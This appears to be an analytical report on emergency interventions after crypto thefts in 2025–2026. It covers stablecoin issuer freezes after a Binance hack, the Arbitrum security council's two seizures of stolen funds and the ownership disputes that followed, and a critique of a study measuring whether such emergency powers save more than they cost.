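Bridge operators objected, with good reason. If a user had moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum during the erased hours, a rollback would have left the money in both places, and the bridge would have owed more than it held. A user who had moved money from Ethereum to Flow would have had it on neither chain.

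Flow switched to "Isolated Recovery", which kept the chain's history and restricted 1,060 accounts, under 0.01% of the total. The Community Governance Council then destroyed the counterfeit tokens, within limits the validators had authorised. This was far narrower than a rollback, but the owners of restricted accounts had not necessarily done anything wrong. Honest users can receive counterfeit tokens, and people who bought them from the thief had already paid.

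### Token issuers

StakeWise could replace the stolen tokens because it had issued them. When thieves took money from Yearn, another protocol, on 30 November 2025, Yearn had to ask an issuer, Redacted Cartel, to do the same. Redacted Cartel destroyed about $2.4 million of its tokens in the attacker's wallet and reissued them to Yearn.

Stablecoin issuers have a similar power over much more money. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether issues USDT, the largest, and Circle issues USDC. Each company keeps a list of blocked addresses in its token's contract and can add to it without asking validators or holders.

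These companies faced their largest test on 29 October 2026. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, is an ordinary company, but it keeps customers' assets on public blockchains. According to Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*, assets began leaving its wallets at 20:05 UTC, and most of the transfers took about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, though North Korea denied involvement. Binance's own investigation, summarised in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), found that the attackers had spent months reaching the system that signs withdrawals, using a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools.

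Tether said it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Circle froze more than $800 million. Financial Express' *Binance hack* cites Binance co-founder Yi He as saying that Ripple froze about $200 million. World Liberty Financial, a venture associated with the Trump family, reportedly froze about $27 million.

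Published totals differ. TRM Labs and Elliptic, two firms that trace stolen crypto, published the most detailed figures. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) came out first.

| Date in 2026 | Whose figure | Stolen | Frozen | Still with the thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 October | TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | About $2.4 billion, in bitcoin and ether only |
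| 30 October | Binance | About $6.3 billion | About $3 billion | No figure |
| 6 November | Elliptic | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | $3.11 billion in linked addresses |
| 20 November | Elliptic | About $6.3 billion | $2.85 billion, frozen or seized | $2.35 billion in linked addresses |

The figures for the amount stolen differ at least partly because prices changed. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that the same transfers were worth $6.36 billion when they happened and $6.23 billion a day later.

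IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* breaks TRM Labs' figure for frozen funds into $2.67 billion in stablecoins that the four issuers froze and a much smaller amount that Arbitrum's security council froze.

Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* reports Elliptic's finding that 54% of the haul was in stablecoins, and that the thieves swapped about $786 million of these before the issuers blocked them. That share of $6.43 billion is about $3.47 billion, and subtracting the $786 million leaves $2.69 billion, almost exactly the stablecoin total from TRM Labs.

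The two firms therefore seem to agree about the stablecoins, so the gap of roughly $150 million between their totals must come mostly from other funds. Elliptic published its figure a week later and also counts seized money, so it probably includes funds that exchanges and other services caught in the meantime. Elliptic's $2.85 billion is the better figure to use because it is later and more precise than Binance's $3 billion, a round number from the day after the theft.

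By the same arithmetic, the issuers froze a little over three-quarters of the stolen stablecoins. The rest escaped in the short time before the freezes. Elliptic's frozen total did not change between 6 and 20 November, so nearly all the freezing happened in the first week or so.

*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI then observed the thieves converting the stolen assets mainly into ether. No company issues ether or bitcoin, so there is no issuer to block the thieves' addresses. The thieves had also taken $1.48 billion directly in bitcoin, which no issuer could have frozen even before the conversion.

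Over the next two weeks, the thieves converted more of the stolen money into bitcoin. Elliptic had traced about $124 million in such swaps by 6 November and $225 million by 9 November. The largest share came from XRP, which, like bitcoin, no issuer can freeze, so EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) is only partly right to describe the swaps as putting the money beyond issuers' reach. Bitcoin did offer better ways to hide the money. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports that at least $247 million had passed through CoinJoin, a method of combining several people's bitcoin payments so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose money went where.

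How much of a theft issuers can freeze depends heavily on which assets are stolen. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, mostly in ether, and only about 3% of it was frozen. In the Binance theft, 44% was frozen. Tether and Circle may have become faster between the two thefts, but more than half of the assets stolen from Binance were tokens that issuers could block, and that alone could account for most of the difference.

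The response reached well beyond the thieves. The FBI asked the industry to block transactions "with or derived from" the thieves' addresses, which can include transactions by people who later received some of the money in an ordinary trade. Binance's lawyers listed about 26,000 addresses. Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* notes that being listed does not prove an address belongs to the thieves.

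Ownership of the frozen money is also unsettled. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and wants the assets back, but some issuers and other businesses require formal legal authorisation before they return anything. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order on up to $6.5 billion and set a hearing for 1 December to consider transferring assets that 18 companies had frozen. The order binds exchanges and issuers, but a thief who holds the keys to a bitcoin wallet can still move the bitcoin.

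*Who Polices the Blockchain?* (2026), a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that governments still have legal authority over finance, while private companies increasingly have the practical means to stop illicit money. That describes the night of the theft well, but it makes the companies sound more independent than they are. Tether follows the US sanctions list and reports working with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries. In January 2026 it froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

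Tether freezes funds routinely as well as in emergencies. It says it has frozen more than $7 billion, mostly linked to fraud and theft, and has returned about $1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement. In April 2026, acting on information from the US Treasury and law enforcement, it froze $344 million at two addresses. The Treasury publicly linked those addresses to Iran's central bank the next day, so the holder lost the use of the money before there was any public decision to contest.

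## How did Arbitrum's council move funds without the owner's key?

On the night of 20 April 2026, the security council of the rollup Arbitrum One took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of a thief's account without the thief's key. To do this, it briefly replaced part of the code that carries transactions into Arbitrum. Nine of the council's twelve members must sign before it can act, but there is no similar limit on the changes it may make to Arbitrum's core contracts.

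### From a forged message to a seized account

The ether came from an attack on KelpDAO, a protocol that issues rsETH, a token representing users' staked ether. The law firm briefing *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (Travers Smith, 2026) explains that KelpDAO's bridge between blockchains relied on a single verifier to confirm messages. On 18 April, attackers got that verifier to confirm a false message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attackers deposited most of the rsETH as collateral with the lending protocol Aave and borrowed real ether against it. Some of that ether ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

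Arbitrum has a contract on Ethereum called the Inbox, through which people send messages and transactions to the rollup. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how it used this contract:

1. It replaced the Inbox's code with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name.
2. It sent a transaction as if from the thief's address, moving the ether to a new address.
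3. It restored the Inbox's original code.

These steps formed one atomic transaction, so either all of them took effect or none did. Nobody else had a chance to use the new function, and Arbitrum kept running throughout.

The new address is a number made up almost entirely of zeros, and nobody is known to have a key to it. The council called this a freeze, which describes the effect well, but it took the stolen money out of the thief's account straight away. Sui's validators, in their case, at first left the stolen money where it was.

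The notice dates the action to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, which is a day late. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared at 12:26 a.m. Eastern that day, and DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on 20 April. The notice probably combines the Eastern time with the UTC date, since it was 3:26 a.m. UTC on 21 April.

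### Why the council didn't ask first

Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing. One council member, quoted by Travers Smith, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". According to Arbitrum's statement, reported by The Block, law enforcement had given the council information about the thief's identity. A commenter on Arbitrum's forum inferred that the authorities had requested the seizure, but the statement does not confirm this.

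The notice gives no reason for acting without a vote of token holders. Supporters on the forum supplied one: the thief would have moved the money before a vote could finish. The timetable for releasing the ether, which also required a vote, makes this convincing. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the proposal to release it, listed these stages:

| Stage | Approximate length |
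|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 days |
| Non-binding vote | 7 days |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 days |
| Binding vote | 14 days, or up to 16 if turnout reaches the quorum late |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days |
| Sending the decision to Ethereum | At least 7 days |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days |

A vote on the seizure would have taken about seven weeks. The need for speed does not explain why the council said so little about its reasoning afterwards, when the ether was safe.

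### The argument on the forum

Most commenters on the notice thanked the council, including some of its sharpest critics. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, called the seizure "the right call" but worried about the ability to impersonate any address. The council had removed the function that allowed this, but he asked what would stop it from adding the function back for another purpose.

Another commenter objected that the council had no published criteria for using its power. They wanted a policy that states what justifies bypassing a vote and who may request emergency action, and that requires a report afterwards. The commenter was more concerned about how the council would handle doubtful cases than easy ones, such as a clear theft with a known culprit.

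The council took funds from only one account, but it chose that limit itself, and the same nine signatures could have emptied a hundred accounts. One defender presented the seizure as a model of emergency authority with a narrow scope, which confuses what the council did with what it had the power to do.

Others pointed out that the council's powers were public. Travers Smith agrees that the power seems to have been part of Arbitrum's design, but suggests that users may not have known about it. Someone could easily know that the council can replace contracts without realising that this lets it take money from any account.

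Particle.news' *Arbitrum Council Freezes $71 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that token holders elect the council's members every six months, and that Arbitrum's leaders describe its emergency powers as transparent and limited to crises. Elections give members a reason to avoid seizures that token holders would dislike, but they offer less protection to someone whose money the council takes by mistake, since that person may have few or no tokens.

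The council also promised that only a governance vote could release the ether. This is its best defence, because it denied the council any say over who would get the money. But the code doesn't seem to enforce that promise. Since the new address has no known key, the DAO can release the ether only by sending another transaction through the Inbox in that address's name. The council can replace the Inbox's code without a vote, so it could presumably send such a transaction itself. The transfer would be public, which is a real deterrent, but nobody would see it in time to stop it.

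### Who owns the April ether?

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other organisations asked the DAO to release the ether to a joint recovery effort. The attack had left a shortfall in rsETH's backing equivalent to about 76,000 tokens, and the ether would cover part of it. The ether would go to a 3-of-4 multisig with signers from Aave Labs, KelpDAO, EtherFi and the security firm Certora.

Delegates broadly agreed that the victims should get the money but disagreed about how to divide it. One wanted Arbitrum's users repaid in full before anyone else, because Arbitrum's council had frozen the funds and users on other chains had no comparable way to recover their money. Other delegates replied that the money had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury, so all the victims should share it equally. By seizing the ether, the council had given the DAO the power to choose between groups of victims,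 most of whom had no vote.

One council member joined this discussion and said they were speaking only as a delegate because their council role in the matter was over. They asked good questions about how the recovery effort would share out losses. Still, nothing stopped the same person from helping to seize the money and then voting on where it should go.

Delegates also worried about being sued. Aave Labs offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The offer had no upper limit and covered gross negligence, but not fraud or wilful misconduct. Delegates would have only indirect protection, through the foundation's insurance.

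On 1 May, the lawyer Charles Gerstein served "Arbitrum DAO" with a restraining notice that forbade it to transfer the ether. According to cryptonewz (2026), he represented families with about $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea. Investigators widely blamed the theft on Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, so the families claimed the ether as North Korean property. They could have done little while the thief held the only key, but the seizure gave control of the ether to people against whom a court could enforce an order.

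Aave asked the court to cancel the notice, arguing that a thief does not become the owner of stolen property. Gerstein replied that the attackers had committed fraud, not theft, according to CoinTurk's *Arbitrum yöneticileri 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’nin iadesini onayladı hukuki süreç bekleniyor*. The difference matters because someone who obtains property by tricking its owner can sometimes become its legal owner, at least until the victim undoes the deal. The attackers had borrowed from Aave under its own rules, using collateral that turned out to be worthless, rather than breaking into it. This makes the families' argument less far-fetched than it sounds, but if they win, the victims of this attack would be paying a debt that North Korea owes to others.

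On 8 May, the court allowed the DAO to vote on moving the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. The restraint would still apply after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend the ether or pass it on without the court's permission. The court also said that voting on the transfer would not violate the notice. This gave delegates protection that Aave's indemnity had not.

The non-binding vote had approved the original plan by more than 90%. The amended version of *[Constitutional] AIP*, dated 11 May, replaced the multisig with Aave LLC's wallet and went to a binding vote. L2BEAT's governance team voted in favour, arguing in the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not forced the DAO's decision. Delegates could indeed refuse, but the court had cleared only one destination, so a "no" vote would have left the ether frozen. One commenter wanted the DAO to send the money directly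 to KelpDAO's bridge, arguing that Aave LLC would be "much easier" to control and sue.

The binding vote also let outsiders check the transaction. One delegate read it and noticed that it would transfer 0.05 ether (about $100) less than the proposal stated. A contributor explained that the difference seemed to cover the network fee, which had to come out of the frozen balance.

The court would decide who owned the ether, so a "yes" vote could change who held it but could not pay any of the victims. The recovery plan was to borrow replacement funds so that Aave's users would not have to wait for the judge's ruling.

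In an earlier case, after thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained an order from the English High Court. Travers Smith recounts that the order required Oazo, the company behind the Oasis application, to use a flaw in its own contracts to recover stolen assets without the thief's key. A judge had therefore considered the claim before Oazo acted, whereas Arbitrum's council didn't have to persuade anyone outside its own membership.

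### The October seizure

The council used the same method at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, about four hours after money began leaving Binance's wallets. In April, it had seized the funds about two days after the theft. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB* gives the amounts as 8,425.997 ether and 74,559,805.2 ARB. Nothing in the code prevented the council from adding the function again, which answered Greenfield's question, though the council did so for the purpose he had approved of.

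ARB is Arbitrum's governance token, so the council had also seized votes. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) explains that the quorum for a vote of this kind is half of the tokens delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million. The stolen ARB was almost half of that minimum. Token holders elect the council, and in principle it could use the same method to take tokens from people trying to vote it out, though there is no sign that the thieves wanted to vote or that the council had any aim except stopping them.

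On 5 November, Binance asked the DAO to return the assets, in a proposal that closely followed Aave's. Three Binance companies offered the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members an indemnity with no upper limit or expiry date. The indemnity, governed by New York law, excluded fraud and wilful misconduct.

Binance also promised to keep the assets separate during legal proceedings, and to give up the assets or their value if a court decided that someone else was entitled to them. Rival claims are plausible because the FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too. However, the families' fraud argument would be weaker here, since the attackers took assets from Binance's wallets rather than borrowing them against collateral.

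The proposal bars both the binding vote and the delivery of the assets while a court order prevents the transfer. According to Coin Insider, the Abu Dhabi injunction of 18 November identifies the Arbitrum Foundation as a party holding frozen assets. Binance had sought the court's orders partly to give such parties a legal basis for returning the money, and Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) reports that Binance alleged no wrongdoing by them. The orders could therefore help the transfer eventually, even if they delay it.

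By 2 December, delegates had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). This met the 150 million quorum before voting was due to close on 4 December. Approval would start a delay of at least 18 days, so Binance could not receive the assets before about 22 December, even without any legal obstacle.

### Has the exception become routine?

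The council's October seizure of funds was its second in 2026. Some press coverage described it as the second use of the council's emergency powers, but the council had also used those powers in May and in early October.

The May action was a response to a flaw, not a theft. The council's notice of 24 May, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), locates the flaw in the timelock that receives the DAO's decisions on Ethereum. Anyone could have sent a message that made Arbitrum's bridge give up its right to submit those decisions. The DAO would then have lost its ability to upgrade the protocol until the council restored it. The council blocked only that message.

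No money was at risk, and the council could have cancelled an attacker's message during its seven-day delay. The council took almost three days to respond, so this was hardly an emergency in the usual sense. But a vote would have taken seven weeks and revealed the flaw to attackers. The council's emergency power was the only quick way to make even a small repair, and here it protected the DAO's authority over the protocol.

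Repairs like this probably should be routine, since they can be narrow and take nothing from anyone. Counting them together with seizures makes the council look more aggressive than it has been, but it also shows that "emergency" covers very different actions. A policy could let the council block a faulty message on its own judgement but set a much stricter test for taking someone's money. During the May vote, one delegate called for a standing policy on assets that the council freezes after thefts from other protocols.

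The method of seizure is already fairly routine, since the council has code that it knows will work and victims have a model for asking for their money back. The decision to seize funds is harder to call routine, because the council has done it only twice, both times after enormous thefts. Still, those seizures have changed what victims can expect. Someone who loses $2 million on Arbitrum next year can ask why the council helped Binance and not them, and without published criteria the council will struggle to give an answer that doesn't sound like favouritism.

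The indemnities may also make the council more willing to act. In April, it seized the ether before Aave offered to cover its legal costs, but by October its members could reasonably expect the victim to make such an offer. Travers Smith warns that investigators could mistakenly trace stolen assets to an innocent person's address. If the council emptied that address, the owner would have to win a DAO vote or go to court. Under terms like Aave's, the theft victim seeking the money would pay for the council's defence.

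## Do emergency controls save more than they cost?

Emergency powers have saved large sums after some thefts, but they have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Users may trust a protocol less because of them, and a thief may gain control of them. Elem and Talmon tried to weigh the savings against these drawbacks, using records of 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and a formula for comparing different kinds of control. Their records support the view that fast intervention saves money, but contain very little about the drawbacks.

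### How much could anyone have saved?

The 705 incidents cost $78.81 billion. Emergency powers could have made a difference to about an eighth of that.

| Type of incident | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses of whole businesses or currencies, such as FTX and Terra | 10 | $61.80 billion |
| Other losses that no intervention could have stopped, such as phishing | 94 | $7.41 billion |
| Technical attacks in which someone could have intervened | 601 | $9.60 billion |
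| Attacks among those 601 in which someone did intervene | 130 | $7.51 billion |

Someone intervened in only about a fifth of the 601 attacks, but those attacks accounted for 78% of the money. Large thefts probably attract more effort, and large protocols can better afford people to watch for them. The 130 interventions are therefore a poor guide to what a pause would do for a small protocol.

The Legitimate Intervention Framework, the project's website, estimates the money saved at $2.51 billion, about 26% of the $9.60 billion at risk. Savings are harder to count than thefts because they depend on what the thief would otherwise have taken. Pausing a pool with $100 million left in it saves the full amount if the thief could have emptied the pool, but nothing if the thief had already taken everything the flaw allowed.

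Fewer than 50 of the 601 attacks caused about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon fitted a power law to the losses, with an exponent of 1.33, which makes a theft ten times as large about a twentieth as common. Such a distribution has infinite variance, so one new theft can sharply change an average based on years of records. The Binance theft happened months after the study, and the $2.85 billion frozen afterwards exceeds the study's ten-year total for money saved, although freezing money does not return it to its owner.

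The evidence that losses are concentrated is clearer than the evidence that they follow this exact curve. Elem and Talmon treat a p-value of less than 0.001 from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far data depart from a fitted curve, as confirmation that the curve fits. In the usual form of the test, a p-value that low means that the data do not fit the curve.

### Who contained the attacks?

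Elem and Talmon classify each intervention by its scope and by who had the authority to order it. Keyholders, such as a protocol's team or a token issuer, act on their own signatures. A delegated body, such as a security council, acts under a mandate from the community. In the category they call governance, the community itself decides, usually by a vote. They had verified data on the timing and outcomes of 52 interventions.

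| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated bodies | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% |

Success here appears to mean the average share of a loss that the interventions prevented. The times are counted from the first credible alert, so they leave out any period before someone noticed the theft. That period lasted six days after attackers took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022.

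Votes have the best results in the table, but those results aren't directly comparable with the other controls'. Elem and Talmon's slides label the five votes "mixed recovery/hybrid", meaning that most of them dealt with money that someone had already secured. Sui's vote, for example, is credited with containing funds that the validators had already frozen.

A sample of five is also very sensitive to how the researchers sort their cases. The Legitimate Intervention Framework gives a different set of figures, in which votes account for six of the 52 cases (11.5%) and have an average success rate of 73.2%. The difference of almost 15 percentage points seems to come from the researchers moving one complete failure to another group, since six cases averaging 73.2% add up to the same total as five averaging 87.8%.

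The gap between delegated bodies and keyholders is not much more reliable. According to the website, interventions usually prevent either more than 80% of a loss or less than 20%. When outcomes vary that much, a 16-point gap between groups of 9 and 38 could easily be due to chance. Elem and Talmon nevertheless call delegated bodies the "sweet spot", faster than a vote and more trusted than keyholders. They may be right, but these success rates are weak evidence for it.

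The cases were also not randomly assigned to keyholders and councils. A team with keys may act as soon as it sees a theft, even one it has little hope of stopping, while a council may meet only when there is still money to save. That would lower the keyholders' success rate even if they were as capable as the councils. A fair comparison would need similar attacks on similar protocols that differed only in who held the emergency powers.

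The method notes on the Legitimate Intervention Framework website say that successful interventions are more likely to become public than failed ones, and that the researchers inferred many response times from blockchain timestamps and voting schedules. Better records could therefore change both the success rates and the response times.

### Has intervention become more successful?

*Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post announcing the project, claims that the success rate of interventions rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025. The same two figures have a different meaning on the website, where Oghenekaro and Talmon (2026), the same two researchers with Elem under another name, report that interventions within 60 minutes prevented 82.5% of losses on average and those after 24 hours only 10.9%.

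The website's charts show the same pair of figures for two comparisons, one between fast and slow interventions and the other between recent and early ones. A labelling mistake is much more likely than two unrelated comparisons matching to a tenth of a percentage point.

The speed figures are also hard to reconcile with the figures for votes. Interventions after 24 hours reportedly prevented only 10.9% of losses, but votes lasting days or weeks averaged 87.8%. For both to be true of the same 52 cases, about 35 other slow interventions would have had to save nothing, and the sample can't include that many because half of the keyholders acted within about 30 minutes. The researchers may have timed the votes from an earlier freeze or used another sample for the speed figures.

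Teams have probably improved. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* reports that keyholders' success rate rose from 45% before 2022 to 68% after 2023, and plausibly attributes the rise to round-the-clock monitoring, automatic alerts and pre-signed emergency transactions. But both rates are well above the study's 38.0% for keyholders over the whole period, so they must come from other cases or another measure. Neither fits easily with a general success rate of 10.9% in 2024.

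The same page counts 157 successful overrides, more than the 130 interventions in the study. 157 is 26.1% of 601, almost exactly the share of money saved, so someone may have applied the percentage of money saved to the number of attacks.

### Do narrow interventions work as well as broad ones?

In the study, interventions that affected one account or feature did no worse than those that stopped a whole protocol or network, and they were slightly faster at the median. If this is true in general, a team rarely needs to halt activity for all users to stop a theft.

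However, the choice of tool depends on the attack. A team can freeze a thief's account only if it knows which account to freeze. Otherwise it may have to halt everything, and the attack is probably confusing and hard to contain by any means. Narrow interventions may therefore have been used in easier cases.

There is also very little data at this level of detail. For delegated bodies acting on single accounts, the website gives a success rate of 92% on some pages and 78% on another. Only nine cases in total involve delegated bodies, so either figure must be based on at most nine of them.

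Elem and Talmon used the scope of each intervention as a proxy for how much it disrupted honest users. They assumed that freezing an account inconveniences fewer people than halting a blockchain, which is a safe assumption in most cases. They found that narrow interventions contained attacks about as well as broad ones, but they did not measure whether narrow ones caused less disruption.

### What is a faster response worth?

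Elem and Talmon's formula puts the costs of a power in the same units so that a designer can compare keyholders, a council and a vote:

**Expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over every type of event, of: probability × (time to contain × damage rate + disruption)**

The standing cost of an emergency power is the harm it does even when unused, such as users' loss of trust. To estimate the cost of emergencies, the designer takes each type of event, multiplies the time needed to contain the attack by the money lost per minute, adds the disruption that the intervention causes, and multiplies the result by the chance that the event happens. The best design has the lowest total of standing and emergency costs.

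Suppose, using invented figures, that a protocol holds $200 million and has a 2% chance of an attack each year, in which a thief would take $1 million a minute. This example leaves out the standing cost and the disruption for now.

- Keyholders who respond in 30 minutes would lose $30 million in an attack, which is an expected loss of $0.6 million a year.
- A council that responds in 90 minutes would lose $90 million, or $1.8 million a year.
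- A vote that takes three days would lose $4.3 billion according to the formula, which is over twenty times what the protocol holds.

The formula therefore needs to cap the loss at the amount at stake, because no attack can take more than that. With a cap of $200 million, the expected loss under the vote is $4.0 million a year. The thief would empty the protocol in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so any vote that took longer would be no better than having no emergency power.

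The value of a fast response depends heavily on how quickly the thief steals. The next table changes only the damage rate.

| Loss per minute | Keyholders, yearly loss | Council, yearly loss | Three-day vote, yearly loss | Keyholders' advantage over the council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $0.06 million | $0.18 million | $4.0 million | $0.12 million |
| $1 million | $0.6 million | $1.8 million | $4.0 million | $1.2 million |
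| $2 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |
| $10 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | Nothing |

Keyholders have a large advantage over the council only when a theft lasts long enough for them to interrupt it but ends before the council can do much. The council's extra hour adds little to the losses from a slow theft, and a very fast theft is over before even the keyholders can act.

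Even that advantage could be erased by a small difference in risk. In the example of the thief who takes $1 million a minute, assume that anyone who compromises the people in control can take the whole $200 million. The keyholders' advantage of $1.2 million a year is 0.6% of that sum, so it disappears if they are 0.6 percentage points a year more likely than the council to lose everything this way. That is about one extra disaster every 170 years, and no protocol has a long enough history to show whether its keyholders are that much riskier.

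The keyholders' emergency power saves $3.4 million a year compared with doing nothing. By the same arithmetic, a protocol would be better off without that power if it added more than 1.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of a total loss. The limit for the council is 1.1 points, but a council that needs more signatures should also be harder to compromise.

Compromise is a serious risk, as the attack on Drift and its 2-of-5 council illustrates. The Legitimate Intervention Framework attributes $2.85 billion of losses to compromised keys, more than to any other cause, including faulty code. Some of those keys controlled ordinary wallets rather than emergency powers, so the figure does not measure what emergency powers cost. But a formula that counts only how quickly keyholders stop other people's attacks omits a major cause of protocol losses.

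The formula also treats disruption as a single shock, however long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that counting disruption by the minute would make a three-day vote look 144 times as destructive as a 30-minute decision by keyholders. As they point out, users can still trade while others deliberate. That is a reason to separate the time before a pause from the length of the pause, but the formula includes only the time before it. A borrower who cannot add collateral for three days may lose far more than one who cannot for an hour.

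One proposed formula estimates the disruption from an emergency intervention by multiplying the share of the system that stops by one minute's trading, then adjusting for the community's attitude to intervention. For a protocol with $144 million of trading a day, it puts the cost of a complete pause at $100,000 before that adjustment, whether the pause lasts ten minutes or ten days. The formula also leaves out false alarms, because it counts disruption only when there is an attack. This favours keyholders over a council, since people who can pause a protocol on their own within minutes will probably do so by mistake more often.

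### Many thefts leave nothing to interrupt

The calculation above assumes that money drains steadily, but many thefts happen all at once. *LookAhead* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which an attacker first puts a malicious program on the blockchain and then steals the money in a single atomic transaction, which nobody can stop halfway. A pause one minute later saves nothing from that transaction, though it can prevent the next one, as it did in Balancer's newer pools.

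Interventions usually prevent either most of a loss or hardly any of it, which may be because thefts don't happen at a steady rate. If they did, an intervention halfway through would save about half of the money, and such results would be common.

Defenders sometimes have a chance to act before a theft. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) studied 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between 2018 and 2022. In 56% of the attacks, the attacker's program was visible on the blockchain before the attacker used it. The gap averaged about an hour for attacks that exploited a protocol's design rather than errors in its code. A council that needs 90 minutes would usually act too late, and keyholders would have to understand an unfamiliar program before it had done any harm.

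Software can react faster than a council. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) proposes a system called FlashGuard, which responds to a pending attack by sending its own transaction. This changes the protocol's state before the blockchain confirms the attack, so the attack fails. For thefts that take a single transaction, this helps more than cutting a council's response time from 90 minutes to 30.

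The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Strategic Framework* projects that the 100 largest protocols could have saved another $2.8 billion to $4.3 billion with narrow freezes that expire unless a vote confirms them. This is 40% to 60% of the $7.09 billion that nobody saved, and the percentages come from the model. If much of that money left in single transactions, a freeze that began after the theft could have saved it only by stopping the thief's account before the thief moved the money elsewhere.

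### Does having a pause mean using it in time?

Zhou and colleagues independently measured how quickly protocols respond. Of 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause. Only 51 of these used it within 48 hours, one of them within the first hour. The median response among the 51 took between 6 and 12 hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the keyholders in Elem and Talmon's sample.

Part of the gap must come from measurement, since Zhou and colleagues measure from the start of the incident rather than the first alert. Teams have probably also become faster since 2022. But Zhou and colleagues also counted protocols that had a pause and failed to use it, while Elem and Talmon's 52 cases are all interventions. A designer who adds a pause today should not assume that the team will use it within half an hour.

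Zhou and colleagues also tested whether defences reduced harm, measured as the money lost combined with any unusual fall in the price of the protocol's token. Faster pauses and public disclosure, taken together, were associated with less harm. Having a pause mechanism and having been audited, taken together, showed no clear effect (p = 0.21, so chance could easily have produced the pattern).

These results fit the common-sense view that a pause helps only if someone uses it soon enough. They do not prove it, because the sample was small and the model did not separate the effect of the pause from that of the audit. They are still useful support for Elem and Talmon's emphasis on speed, from researchers who used different data and a different method.

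### The standing cost

Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost by multiplying the protocol's market value by a discount rate and then by 1 minus a sentiment score. The score runs from −1, when everyone is hostile to intervention, to +1, when everyone approves. At +1 the standing cost would be zero, and at −1 it would be double what it is at a score of 0.

The researchers calculated the sentiment score by running forum and Twitter posts through VADER, a program that rates text mainly by its positive and negative words. The average across 271 posts was +0.028, which would reduce the standing cost by less than 3%. Their formula assumes that approval lowers the cost of emergency powers, so it would show this effect whatever people had written, yet they present the result as evidence of the effect. They did not test the link between sentiment and cost against token prices, deposits or users'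 decisions to leave.

The score is also doubtful. It is the average of ten group averages, so three posts about Gnosis Chain count for as much as 50 posts about emergency pauses in general. Counting every post equally gives a score of about +0.007. VADER may also misread important posts, such as a sarcastic "great, so they can just switch it off", which contains a positive word and no negative ones.

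Most posts about an incident come from people reacting to a theft, often with relief that someone stopped it. The standing cost falls on people who avoid a protocol because they dislike the emergency power, and they may never post about it. *Legitimate Overrides* asks readers how to quantify this cost and what discount rate to use, fairly acknowledging that the most important number is missing.

A small discount could change the choice of design. If the illustrative protocol's tokens were worth $500 million, a discount 0.24 percentage points larger for keyholders than for a council would amount to $1.2 million, the same amount the keyholders save in a year by acting faster. A fall in the tokens' value is a one-off loss, while the saving recurs, so a proper comparison would also have to put both over the same period, which the formula does not do.

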